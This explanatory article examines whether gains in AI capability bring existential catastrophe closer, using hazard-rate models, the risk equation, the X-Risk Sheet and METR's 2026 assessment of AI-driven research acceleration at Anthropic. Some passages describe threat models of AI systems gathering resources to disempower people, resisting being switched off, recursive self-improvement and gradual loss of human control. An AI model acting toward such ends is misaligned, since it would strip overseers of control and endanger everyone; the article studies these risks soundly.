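# Does rising AI capability bring existential catastrophe closer and make society less safe?

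## What the argument says

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Writers on the subject commonly list artificial intelligence (AI) among the possible causes, alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Some of them also argue that gains in the general ability of AI systems bring forward the date at which an existential catastrophe could occur. They argue that these gains also make society less safe in general, because they increase the harm that people and machines can do, weaken caution, and move economic and political control from people to automated systems and the firms that run them. Critics answer that capable AI could also strengthen defences, speed up safety research and reduce other threats, so holding it back carries safety risks too.

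An "existential" catastrophe can be something other than extinction. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an essay from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also counts "an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity". That definition covers a world where everybody is alive and well fed but people have permanently lost any say over their future, though not a war that kills half a billion people if civilisation later recovers.

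General capabilities are abilities useful across most tasks, such as reasoning, planning and research, as opposed to skill in one application such as climate modelling. Much of the vocabulary here comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by the machine-learning researchers Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), which ties the term to performance on "typical" tasks, environments and problems. "General" cannot mean every task, because a theorem shows that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over every mathematically definable task. The paper's examples also include prediction, data compression, following clear instructions and recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems designing and building more capable successors with little or no human work. The term therefore covers most of what AI companies do.

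Two measures of risk also need separating. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet; the economists Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use it in this sense. Total risk is the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, or, as Stephen McAleese puts it in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), the cumulative probability over time. If $h(t)$ is the hazard rate at time $t$, then

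$$\text{total risk} = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_0^\infty h(t)\,dt\right)$$

Total risk therefore depends on the area under the hazard curve, not on when the hazard occurs. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives civilisation an average lifetime of about a hundred years, and a hazard of 0.1% gives about a thousand. Hendrycks and Mazeika make the same point with "nines of reliability". Going from 99% to 99.9% safe cuts the chance of failure tenfold and lengthens the expected lifetime tenfold. But any constant hazard, however small, eventually makes catastrophe certain. Total risk stays below 100% only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, so much of the dispute is about how AI would affect every other danger, and for how long.

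### Three claims that people run together

The timing claim is that gains in AI capability bring a possible catastrophe closer. The total-risk claim is that these gains make a catastrophe more likely to ever happen. The control claim is that they reduce human control over the economy and the state even if no accident follows.

An example with invented numbers shows how the timing claim can be true while the total-risk claim is false. Suppose that building superhuman AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe whenever it happens, and that nothing else threatens humanity. This is a step risk, which is incurred once, unlike a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in some condition. Building the AI in 2035 instead of 2045 brings the danger ten years closer but leaves total risk at 10%. Now suppose instead that each year of preparation cuts the chance by 0.2 percentage points,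 so that it falls from 12% in 2035 to 10% in 2045. Building the AI in 2035 then also raises total risk, by two percentage points. In this example, earlier arrival raises total risk only if people would have used the extra years to reduce the danger.

Rising AI capability could also make society safer. McAleese argues that delaying superintelligent AI gives researchers longer to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, but also leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers that such an AI might reduce, such as synthetic biology. Whether delay helps then depends largely on how big the risk from AI is compared with the other risks. Aschenbrenner and Trammell make a stronger claim about technology as a whole, that faster development may raise the hazard rate (the risk of catastrophe at a given time) in the short run but still typically lower the probability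 that a catastrophe ever occurs.

According to the control claim, people can lose control to AI even if nothing malfunctions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is the fullest recent statement of this claim. Its survey of earlier work goes back to a 2019 essay in which Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" caused by machines that are good at getting whatever people can measure. It also quotes Critch and Russell, who in 2023 described institutions gradually handing control to AI because automated firms operate faster and prefer to trade with each other. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the process as a causal chain in which "AIs with general capabilities" are the source of danger, the displacement of human labour is the event, and lost autonomy is a result. Nobody can remove the danger at its source without giving up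 benefits that people want from AI, so most of the work of managing it has to come later, in how societies absorb AI and meet people's needs.

The control claim overlaps with the total-risk claim when the loss of control is permanent and severe, since that would be an existential catastrophe by definition. A partial loss that people could still reverse would not be an existential catastrophe, though they might well say it made society less safe.

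### What "generically" adds

The strong form of the argument is that capability gains make society *generically* less safe, meaning that most ways of raising capability, though not all, reduce safety. The claim doesn't depend on predicting a particular failure, just as raising the speed limit makes roads more dangerous even if nobody can predict which car will crash. One AI system that catches malware is therefore not enough to refute the claim, nor is a list of frightening scenarios enough to establish it.

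*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how existing AI could act as a risk factor, meaning something that makes other catastrophes more likely without being a catastrophe itself. AI could do this by changing the balance of power between groups and by damaging the information people rely on, neither of which requires a superhuman machine.

There is a good objection to leaving the failure unnamed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a claim about an existential outcome needs a credible pathway to a specified, permanent endpoint, taking account of safeguards, surviving capacity and chances of restoration. It also locates much of the danger in operational access, scale of deployment and institutional dependence, as well as in cognitive performance. That seems right. The argument can say that society becomes less safe without naming a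 particular failure, because ordinary harms are many and various, but a claim that extinction is closer must eventually specify how it would happen.

Some capabilities also probably matter more than others. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) singled out the abilities that let a system act on its own, such as planning and using memory, as likely to raise the risk of losing control disproportionately. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) ties serious danger to systems that are both highly capable and autonomous, built by developers who do not understand what goals the systems acquire in training. If the danger comes from these specific features, general capability is only a proxy for it.

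The claim also has two readings. On the all-else-equal reading, safety work, laws and defences stay as they would otherwise have been, so a model that arrives in 2027 instead of 2029 arrives when only the defences of 2027 are in place. On the all-things-considered reading, these can change in response. Defenders can use the new model to find and fix weak points, governments can legislate after a scare, and richer societies can spend more on protection. Someone can consistently accept the argument on the all-else-equal reading and reject it all things considered.

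*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) shows where the readings differ. It warns that if AI systems took over AI research, they could bring forward biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, and leave society less time to adapt. They could also accelerate safety research. But in some fields, protection depends more than the threat does on physical work that AI is less able to speed up. Whether the all-things-considered claim is true depends largely on how common such fields are.

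Even the all-else-equal reading is less trivial than it looks. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a more intelligent model might avoid failures more easily, and that an agent that understands the world better is less likely to cause unwanted side effects. These effects come from the capability itself, not from anyone's response to it, so they still count when everything else is held fixed.

### The risk equation

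To sort such effects, Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a formula from the safety engineering of chemical plants and other dangerous systems:

$$\text{Risk} = \frac{\text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}}{\text{Ability to cope}}$$

"Hazard" here means how severe and how common a source of danger is, and is unrelated to the hazard rate above. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with the danger. Vulnerability is how easily the danger damages them, and ability to cope is how well they can recover. A chemical company can reduce the risk of a leak by using milder chemicals (less hazard), building far from towns (less exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). The formula is illustrative, and the multiplication sign means only that the terms interact.

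Each mechanism in the argument about AI changes a different part of it, and capability can often push back on the same part.

| Claimed effect of a capability gain | Term it changes | Effect in the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get stronger tools, and failures do more damage | Hazard rises | A more capable system may fail less often |
| AI systems take on more roles, and more important ones | Exposure rises | Better monitoring catches dangerous behaviour sooner |
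| Danger arrives before defences are ready | Vulnerability rises | AI speeds up the work on defences |
| Competing firms cut corners on safety | Hazard and vulnerability rise | Cheaper safety features make caution less costly |
| People lose the skill and authority to take over again (enfeeblement) | Ability to cope falls | AI advice may help people decide more wisely |

The formula has no term for time, so an earlier date raises risk only if people would have used the lost years to reduce vulnerability or improve their ability to cope. The example of 2035 and 2045 shows the same difference between the timing claim and the total-risk claim.

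The formula's denominator, people's ability to cope, creates a different problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that this ability might be zero if people lost control of a strong AI system, and they conclude that the risk of a permanent catastrophe is infinite. This is a fair way of saying that nobody recovers from extinction, but it is useless as arithmetic because every existential danger comes out infinite, even the wildly improbable ones, so the probabilities have to come from another source.

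### Where the idea of hastening comes from

The argument descends from a 2002 paper on existential risks by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The paper is associated with the principle of differential technological development, which is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The principle is more about the order in which technologies arrive than the overall pace. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the paper when they urge researchers to improve safety "differentially", meaning by more than general progress alone would improve it.

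A researcher trying to improve some measure of safety may do so by making the model more intelligent overall, a side effect called a capabilities externality. "Pragmatic AI Safety", a sequence of forum posts from 2022, warned that this hastens capabilities and the onset of existential risk, and that a growing safety field might simply bring superintelligence sooner. It added that even pure safety work could hasten the danger a little, because safe products sell, and that any public discussion of the danger could do the same, but that giving up on safety for that reason would be self-defeating. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) goes much further. It assumes that AI is an existential threat and argues that efforts to reduce the risk may be increasing it.

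The 2022 paper turned the idea into the X-Risk Sheet, a fifteen-item questionnaire for researchers to attach to their safety papers. Item ten asks for a way in which the work "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks". This devil's-advocate question is meant to make researchers look for drawbacks in their own work, so an answer to it is not a finding. Hendrycks and Mazeika's own examples are modest. For a project that tested whether game-playing agents behave morally, the answer was that the team had made a widely used piece of software run a language model more efficiently, which helps everybody else too.

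Other researchers have also filled in the sheet. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) uses it to argue that better forecasts would improve institutions' decisions and lower the risk of conflict. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) says little in answer to the question about hastening, only that the work might hasten AI in the way any comprehensive model of society might. *Representation Engineering* (2023) answers that its method steers a finished model without broadly improving it, but that people who worry less about deceptive AI as a result might race harder to develop it. In that case, the onset of risk would come closer without any gain in capability.

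Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) state the hastening claim most plainly in *The Expertise Problem*, a study of how to train AI systems on feedback from human teachers who differ in expertise. This kind of training had already greatly improved language models, and they wrote that such gains "plausibly contribute to hastening transformative AI and x-risk". They added that the method might let more people train advanced systems for antisocial purposes. They still expected the work to reduce existential risk on balance, though they were unsure. They therefore accepted the timing claim for their own research but leaned against the total-risk claim.

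### Who makes the stronger claim

Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that building ever stronger AI "at least amplifies existing risks", giving weaponisation and disinformation as examples, but they call the overall effects of increased capabilities on safety "simply mixed". They add that humanity will eventually need those capabilities to reach its full potential. Hendrycks's later *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is darker in tone, but its claims are still conditional. A team that mistook general progress for safety could hasten more capable models and shorten the time for learning to control them, and rapid automation could erode human control.

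*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states as a general rule that more capable AI systems create larger-scale risks. This rule concerns the size of the risks and leaves open how much protection grows alongside them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down the reasoning of people with opposed views on AI risk, records a similar rule among the pessimists. They argue that the damage a system can do when it fails scales with its capability, so civilisation-scale AI leads to civilisation-scale catastrophe. Pessimistic arguments about pace were more common, with ten speakers arguing that technology grows faster than human wisdom and oversight, and nine that AI progress outruns safety. These counts measure how widespread the arguments are among the people studied, not whether they are sound.

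80,000 Hours comes closest to making the full generic claim. It argues that as automation rapidly transforms the world, all the particular risks of AI become more likely and potentially much harder to deal with. One reason is that AI systems have a better chance of gathering the resources to disempower people if they already hold crucial roles in the economy. Another is that automated research may produce new weapons faster than anyone can build protection against them. Both reasons depend on speed and wide deployment, so they support the claim much better for fast, thorough automation of the economy than for capability gains in general.

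## How capability gains bring the danger forward in time

Suppose a catastrophe becomes possible once AI systems reach a certain level of ability, such as being able to run a research programme without people or stop people from switching them off. Nobody knows where that level lies, but a capability gain made today still brings the danger forward if the level is ahead of us and the gain gets developers there sooner.

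A capability gain can bring the danger forward in four ways. It moves AI closer to a dangerous level of capability. Other developers learn from it. It attracts money, which pays for more gains. And the improved system can help its makers build a better one.

A capability gain can bring the danger forward by less than it seems to. If a dangerous system needs both reliable planning and long-term memory, and memory will take another five years regardless, then solving planning two years early doesn't change the date. Developers can also make a gain early that they would otherwise have made later. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered this as an explanation for a jump in early 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its new model Mythos cost about five times more, which suggested to him that it was also about five times larger.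 A company can train a much bigger model ahead of schedule, but it can't repeat that leap every few months, so such a jump brings near dates forward a lot and distant ones much less.

Methods spread through published papers, through staff who change employers, and through products that rivals can study. Open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, spread them fastest because the recipient doesn't have to repeat the training. Outsiders can't easily measure how much this matters at the frontier, but the developers' own behaviour provides some evidence. In November 2026 Anthropic blacked out large parts of an outside study of its research. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also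 said that they were commercially sensitive. Both reasons imply that Anthropic thinks its rivals could use what it knows.

Investment takes longer to have an effect. A successful model brings in customers and investors, and the developer spends the money on researchers and on compute, the processing power used for AI training and experiments. Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani wrote in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public that November, in what could be the biggest stock market debut ever. One company's success also draws some money to its competitors, since investors who missed the first company look for the next. But data centres take a long time to build, and funding depends on investors continuing to expect a return.

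### When AI research speeds itself up

The help that AI gives to AI research differs from the other channels because it can feed on itself. Whether it does depends on a race between two quantities. Let $T_n$ be the time that developers need for one step up in capability. Once they have taken it, the better model makes their research $s$ times as fast. But they have also used up the easiest improvements, so the next step of the same size takes $d$ times as much work. The next step therefore takes

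$$T_{n+1} = T_n \times \frac{d}{s}$$

If $s$ is larger than $d$, each step takes less time than the one before and progress compounds. If $s$ is smaller than $d$, each step takes longer and the effect fades. With invented numbers, where the first step takes 12 months and each further step needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the results are:

| Effect of each step on research speed | Months for steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Total |
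|---|---|---|
| None ($s = 1$) | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | 97.5 months |
| 1.2 times as fast (fades) | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 | 69.2 months |
| 1.8 times as fast (compounds) | 12, 10, 8.3, 6.9 | 37.3 months |

In the compounding case, the formula allows infinitely many steps within six years. That's impossible, so at some point $s$ would have to fall or $d$ would have to rise, though a great deal could happen before then.

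The middle row matters more for the timing claim. The feedback there is too weak to sustain itself, and each step takes longer than the last, yet the fourth step still arrives more than two years earlier than it would without AI's help. AI brings later steps forward as long as $s$ exceeds 1, even if $s$ does not exceed $d$, which an "intelligence explosion" would require.

The formula leaves out growth in staff and compute, which would also shorten the steps. Progress can therefore speed up for a while even if the feedback from AI alone would fade, so we can't tell from an observed acceleration which row of the table describes the world. $s$ is also unlikely to stay constant. If AI makes half of the research work instantaneous and leaves the other half untouched, research goes only twice as fast, because people still have to do the other half. The pace could then jump if AI took over the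 remaining slow part.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had already examined one attempt to measure this feedback. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the company's models at that time carried very little risk of automating research catastrophically, but it didn't think Anthropic's evidence established this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do the whole job, which is the situation in the middle row of the table.

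The best evidence so far on AI speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcounts, internal surveys, and figures on training efficiency. They did not test the unreleased models, and Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they neither requested nor received access to do so.

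The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence into account, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

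Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of which models to include, or the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. When METR varied its assumptions about difficulty, its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This wider range is a better guide to what METR knows, and its low end would mean almost no acceleration.

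Including models from every developer also lowered the figure, to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth and account for part of the doubling, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The unreleased models, however, make a lasting change in the trend more plausible. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company has not launched. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October.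 A sceptic can fairly call one or two fast points at the end of a series a single jump, but that explanation is less plausible when several more points follow the same steeper line.

#### How much of it comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, and AI adds the other 0.8. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about AI's share.

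METR, which had Anthropic's compute figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though that would be the simplest way to improve AI faster. Compute could still be responsible for much of the progress, even if it kept growing at its old rate. Beforehand, METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because improvements get harder to find and other inputs would have had to grow remarkably fast to compensate. If compute did not grow that fast, the obvious remaining candidates are researchers, better methods and AI assistance.

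Employees' own reports are weak evidence that AI is speeding up their work. In informal polls, where staff voted with emoji reactions, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence, and it has good reason to distrust such reports. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes an experiment from early 2025 in which METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 of their own tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools were much weaker then, so the experiment is a poor guide to today's productivity, but it shows how badly skilled people can misjudge their own.

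Even an accurate twelvefold gain would be compatible with a company that moves only twice as fast. If AI sped up about 55% of the necessary work by a factor of twelve and left the rest alone, the whole would go twice as fast:

$$\frac{1}{0.45 + 0.55/12} \approx 2$$

The remaining 45% might consist of waiting for training runs or deciding which experiments are worth running. One researcher told METR that some ideas used to go untested because programming them took a day or two, and that staff now try out far more. Running more experiments helps only to the extent that some of them turn out to be useful.

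For now, people still do the research, with AI assisting. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, and it saw no significant bottleneck in methods, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident about that, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

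#### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that a redaction mattered to a conclusion but could not show readers the evidence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore see an estimate of how much faster progress has become, but not the best evidence on whether $d$ is catching up with $s$ in the formula.

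METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them. Publishing everything would therefore have let other people try to interpret the evidence, but it would not have settled the matter.

METR says it may be overstating or understating the acceleration. It may be overstating it if it has given too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, or to an unusually slow period at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. It may be understating the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again recently, if automating more research tasks speeds things up further, or if the index misses some of the growth in real-world effects.

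Anthropic's earlier public statements seem to have understated how much AI was speeding up its research. In August it said that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

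If the doubled pace continued, Anthropic would reach in two years a level of ability that would have taken four at its old rate. Reaching it would take about three years at 1.3 times the old rate, and about sixteen months at three times. METR's guess implies that without AI's help, Anthropic would be progressing at roughly 1.2 times its old rate. It would then reach the same level in about three years and four months, so AI would account for about sixteen of the 24 months saved at the doubled pace. These estimates assume that benchmark scores rise in step with the abilities that make a system dangerous, which nobody has shown.

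### Other measures of the pace

METR also estimates a "time horizon" for individual models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the longer period from 2019 to 2025.

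By May 2026 METR had rated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on this measure, but warned that its current tasks can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours. The estimates also depend on modelling choices, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Finishing a task in a test isn't quite the same as doing the job, either. METR found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written program changes that passed the automatic tests in a standard coding benchmark.

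Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows steadier progress over the past year. The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch had measured since 2024. Progress did speed up around 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, using four measures of capability, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But the public index shows no second doubling after October 2025 like the one METR reports for Anthropic.

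Both findings can be right. Epoch tracks the best score from any developer, and Anthropic may have started further behind and grown faster. The public index also leaves out unreleased models, where the acceleration is clearest. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see an unchanged trend apart from one step up at Mythos. Unreleased models matter as much as released ones for estimating when the first dangerous system might appear, so METR's figure deserves weight. But a company that is catching up doesn't bring that date forward by as much as its own growth rate suggests.

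AI capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports both this difficulty and the rapid improvement as main conclusions of METR's tests of public models. A test that the best models nearly always pass can no longer show how fast they are improving, so the evidence is weakest for the most capable models, which matter most for judging how soon the danger could arrive.

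### The case for later dates

Several sceptical assessments came out before METR's study of 5 November. Tom Cunningham and his co-authors argued in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research are too weak to sustain themselves. In the same month the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?*, read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, although its models had kept improving on other tests. Todd had also doubted that AI was feeding back into Anthropic's research at the time of the jump in early 2026, and thought a larger model was one of the likelier explanations for the jump.

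METR's findings don't refute any of these. Naam looked at a different company, and Cunningham's group made a claim about whether the loop can sustain itself, which can't be settled by measuring a doubling. If they are right, the fading row of the table applies, where AI still brings dates forward but each further step takes longer. METR's study does weaken the view that AI had hardly begun to affect the pace of research. Some well-informed people held a milder version of that view. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

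Forecasts of when AI will match people differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026, also before METR's study. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The institute's definition required AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could become dangerous long before it met that standard, for instance by being superb at AI research but mediocre at law. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

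thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd, who by November had extended Anthropic's data on the share of research that its models lead. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Todd's change of emphasis since the spring is notable, but his forecast assumes that the trend will continue. The share of work that AI leads could rise quickly through the easy tasks and then stall on the ones that need judgment. METR's failure to find a bottleneck is some evidence against this, though METR has low confidence in that finding.

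The timing claim is about how much a capability gain changes the date AGI arrives, which no survey measures. Late forecasts are therefore less direct evidence against the claim than they seem. Someone can expect AGI in 2050 and believe that today's gains brought it forward from 2060, or expect it in 2028 and believe that it would have arrived then anyway.

### Whether rivals would have done it anyway

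A developer can accept all of this and still argue that holding back an advance would barely delay the dangerous system, because a competitor would make the same advance a few months later. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI claims strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, so Anthropic is not the only company working towards one.

Suppose one company is always six months ahead of its only rival, and the rival learns nothing from it. If the leader shut down tomorrow, the first dangerous system would arrive six months later than it otherwise would have, however many advances the leader would have made before then. The delays don't add up, because the rival was already going to make each advance six months after the leader. If each advance speeds up the next, the leader's advantage in ability grows, but the rival still reaches each level six months later.

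The argument is weakest where it assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If the rival relies on the leader's papers, products and former employees, it will slow down too when the leader stops, and the delay will exceed six months. A company whose methods spread widely is therefore harder to replace than its lead suggests. McCandlish's worry about handing rivals a roadmap is hard to reconcile with the idea that they would soon have everything anyway. If they already had the same methods, hiding them would protect very little. Anthropic's secrecy reduces how much it helps others, but the company still draws investors into the industry and uses its unpublished advances to build its next model.

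The replaceability objection also applies only to one company at a time. Two developers can each truthfully say that the other would have gone ahead, but if both stopped, the danger would be delayed by much more than the gap between them. The objection therefore shows a limit on what a single firm can achieve by holding back, but it does not refute the claim that the industry's combined gains bring the danger closer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed his September 2026 call for slower progress to the entire industry.

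The objection is much stronger for a small contribution. Daniels-Koch and Freedman worried about their own study, but many groups work on training AI with human feedback, and a large company could probably reproduce most of the study's results once it needed them. The study might have moved the date by days or not at all.

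## Whether an earlier date means a higher total risk

If superhuman AI arrives earlier, people have less time to prepare for it, but they also spend less time exposed to dangers that it might remove. The earlier date raises total risk only if the lost preparation time adds more risk than the shorter exposure removes.

The comparison is between the step risk of building the AI and state risks such as nuclear war, which grow with every year of waiting. Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum essay that builds on it. Toby Ord calls a step risk a "transition risk" in *The Precipice*.

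In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that could be immediately fatal. Every day without treatment carries a small chance of a fatal heart attack, and these chances add up. Operating today instead of next year spares the patient a year of the disease, and it makes the operation more dangerous only if a better surgeon or a safer method would have become available by then.

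AI isn't purely a step risk. Bostrom grants that there may be no single moment at which anyone launches superintelligence. He also thinks that systems just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading the ability to make biological weapons or by raising the stakes between great powers until they go to war. Stopping at that point would avoid the step risk but create a new state risk, so the danger depends on how capable AI is when developers pause, as well as on how long they pause.

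### A worked example

Suppose that building superhuman AI has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe if nobody prepares, and that every ten years of preparation halve that chance. After $S$ years' worth of preparation, the step fails with probability $0.5 \times 2^{-S/10}$. Suppose also that all other dangers together have a probability $b$ of causing an existential catastrophe each year, and that a successful AI puts an end to them. If the step comes after $t$ years, then

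$$\text{total risk} = 1 - (1-b)^{t}\left(1 - 0.5 \times 2^{-S/10}\right)$$

With invented numbers, where $b$ is 0.2% a year and each year brings one year's worth of preparation, the results are:

| | Step at year 5 | Step at year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that another catastrophe comes first | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Chance that the step fails | 35.4% | 25.0% |
| Total risk | 36.0% | 26.5% |

Going early avoids one percentage point of background risk but adds about ten points of step risk. The early date would have the lower total risk only if background risk exceeded about 2.9% a year, a rate at which a civilisation would last about 34 years on average. Accepting that figure would take a very pessimistic view of nuclear war and pandemics, since most terrible disasters would still leave survivors who could rebuild.

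The result changes if preparation speeds up along with AI. If people could fit ten years' worth of preparation into five calendar years, the early step would fail only 25% of the time. Total risk would be 25.7%, slightly less than for the late step, because humanity would also have spent less time exposed to other risks. For the two dates to carry the same total risk, preparation would have to go about 1.9 times as fast, slightly less than double.

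The example assumes that successful AI removes every other danger, which favors arriving early. If those dangers continued afterwards, arriving early would not shorten exposure to them. It would also lengthen exposure to any lasting danger the AI itself brought.

Waiting lowers total risk as long as another year of preparation raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than a year of background risk reduces it, a rule that Bostrom credits to a 2021 model by Binder. In the example, the best date is about 42 years away, when total risk falls to 10.6%. The 42-year figure is unreliable, because nobody knows whether research would keep halving the danger for that long. But it does show that someone who wants only to minimise total risk, and who thinks that background risk is low and preparation works, should be willing to wait decades.

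At that date the step itself would still have a 2.8% chance of failing. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. More worryingly, it finds that selfish decision-makers would rationally accept bigger gambles than humanity should. Better safety techniques might then not always reduce the danger, presumably because such people would respond by deploying AGI sooner.

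### Time to prepare and models to study

Some preparation takes calendar time no matter how good AI gets. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. AI can help a legislator draft a bill in an afternoon, but it can't bring the next election forward or give a new inspectorate ten years of experience. It also can't shorten the years of successful use that lead people to trust some methods.

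The same limit applies to medicine. Bostrom is optimistic about what AI could do for health, but he doesn't expect systems just short of AGI to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

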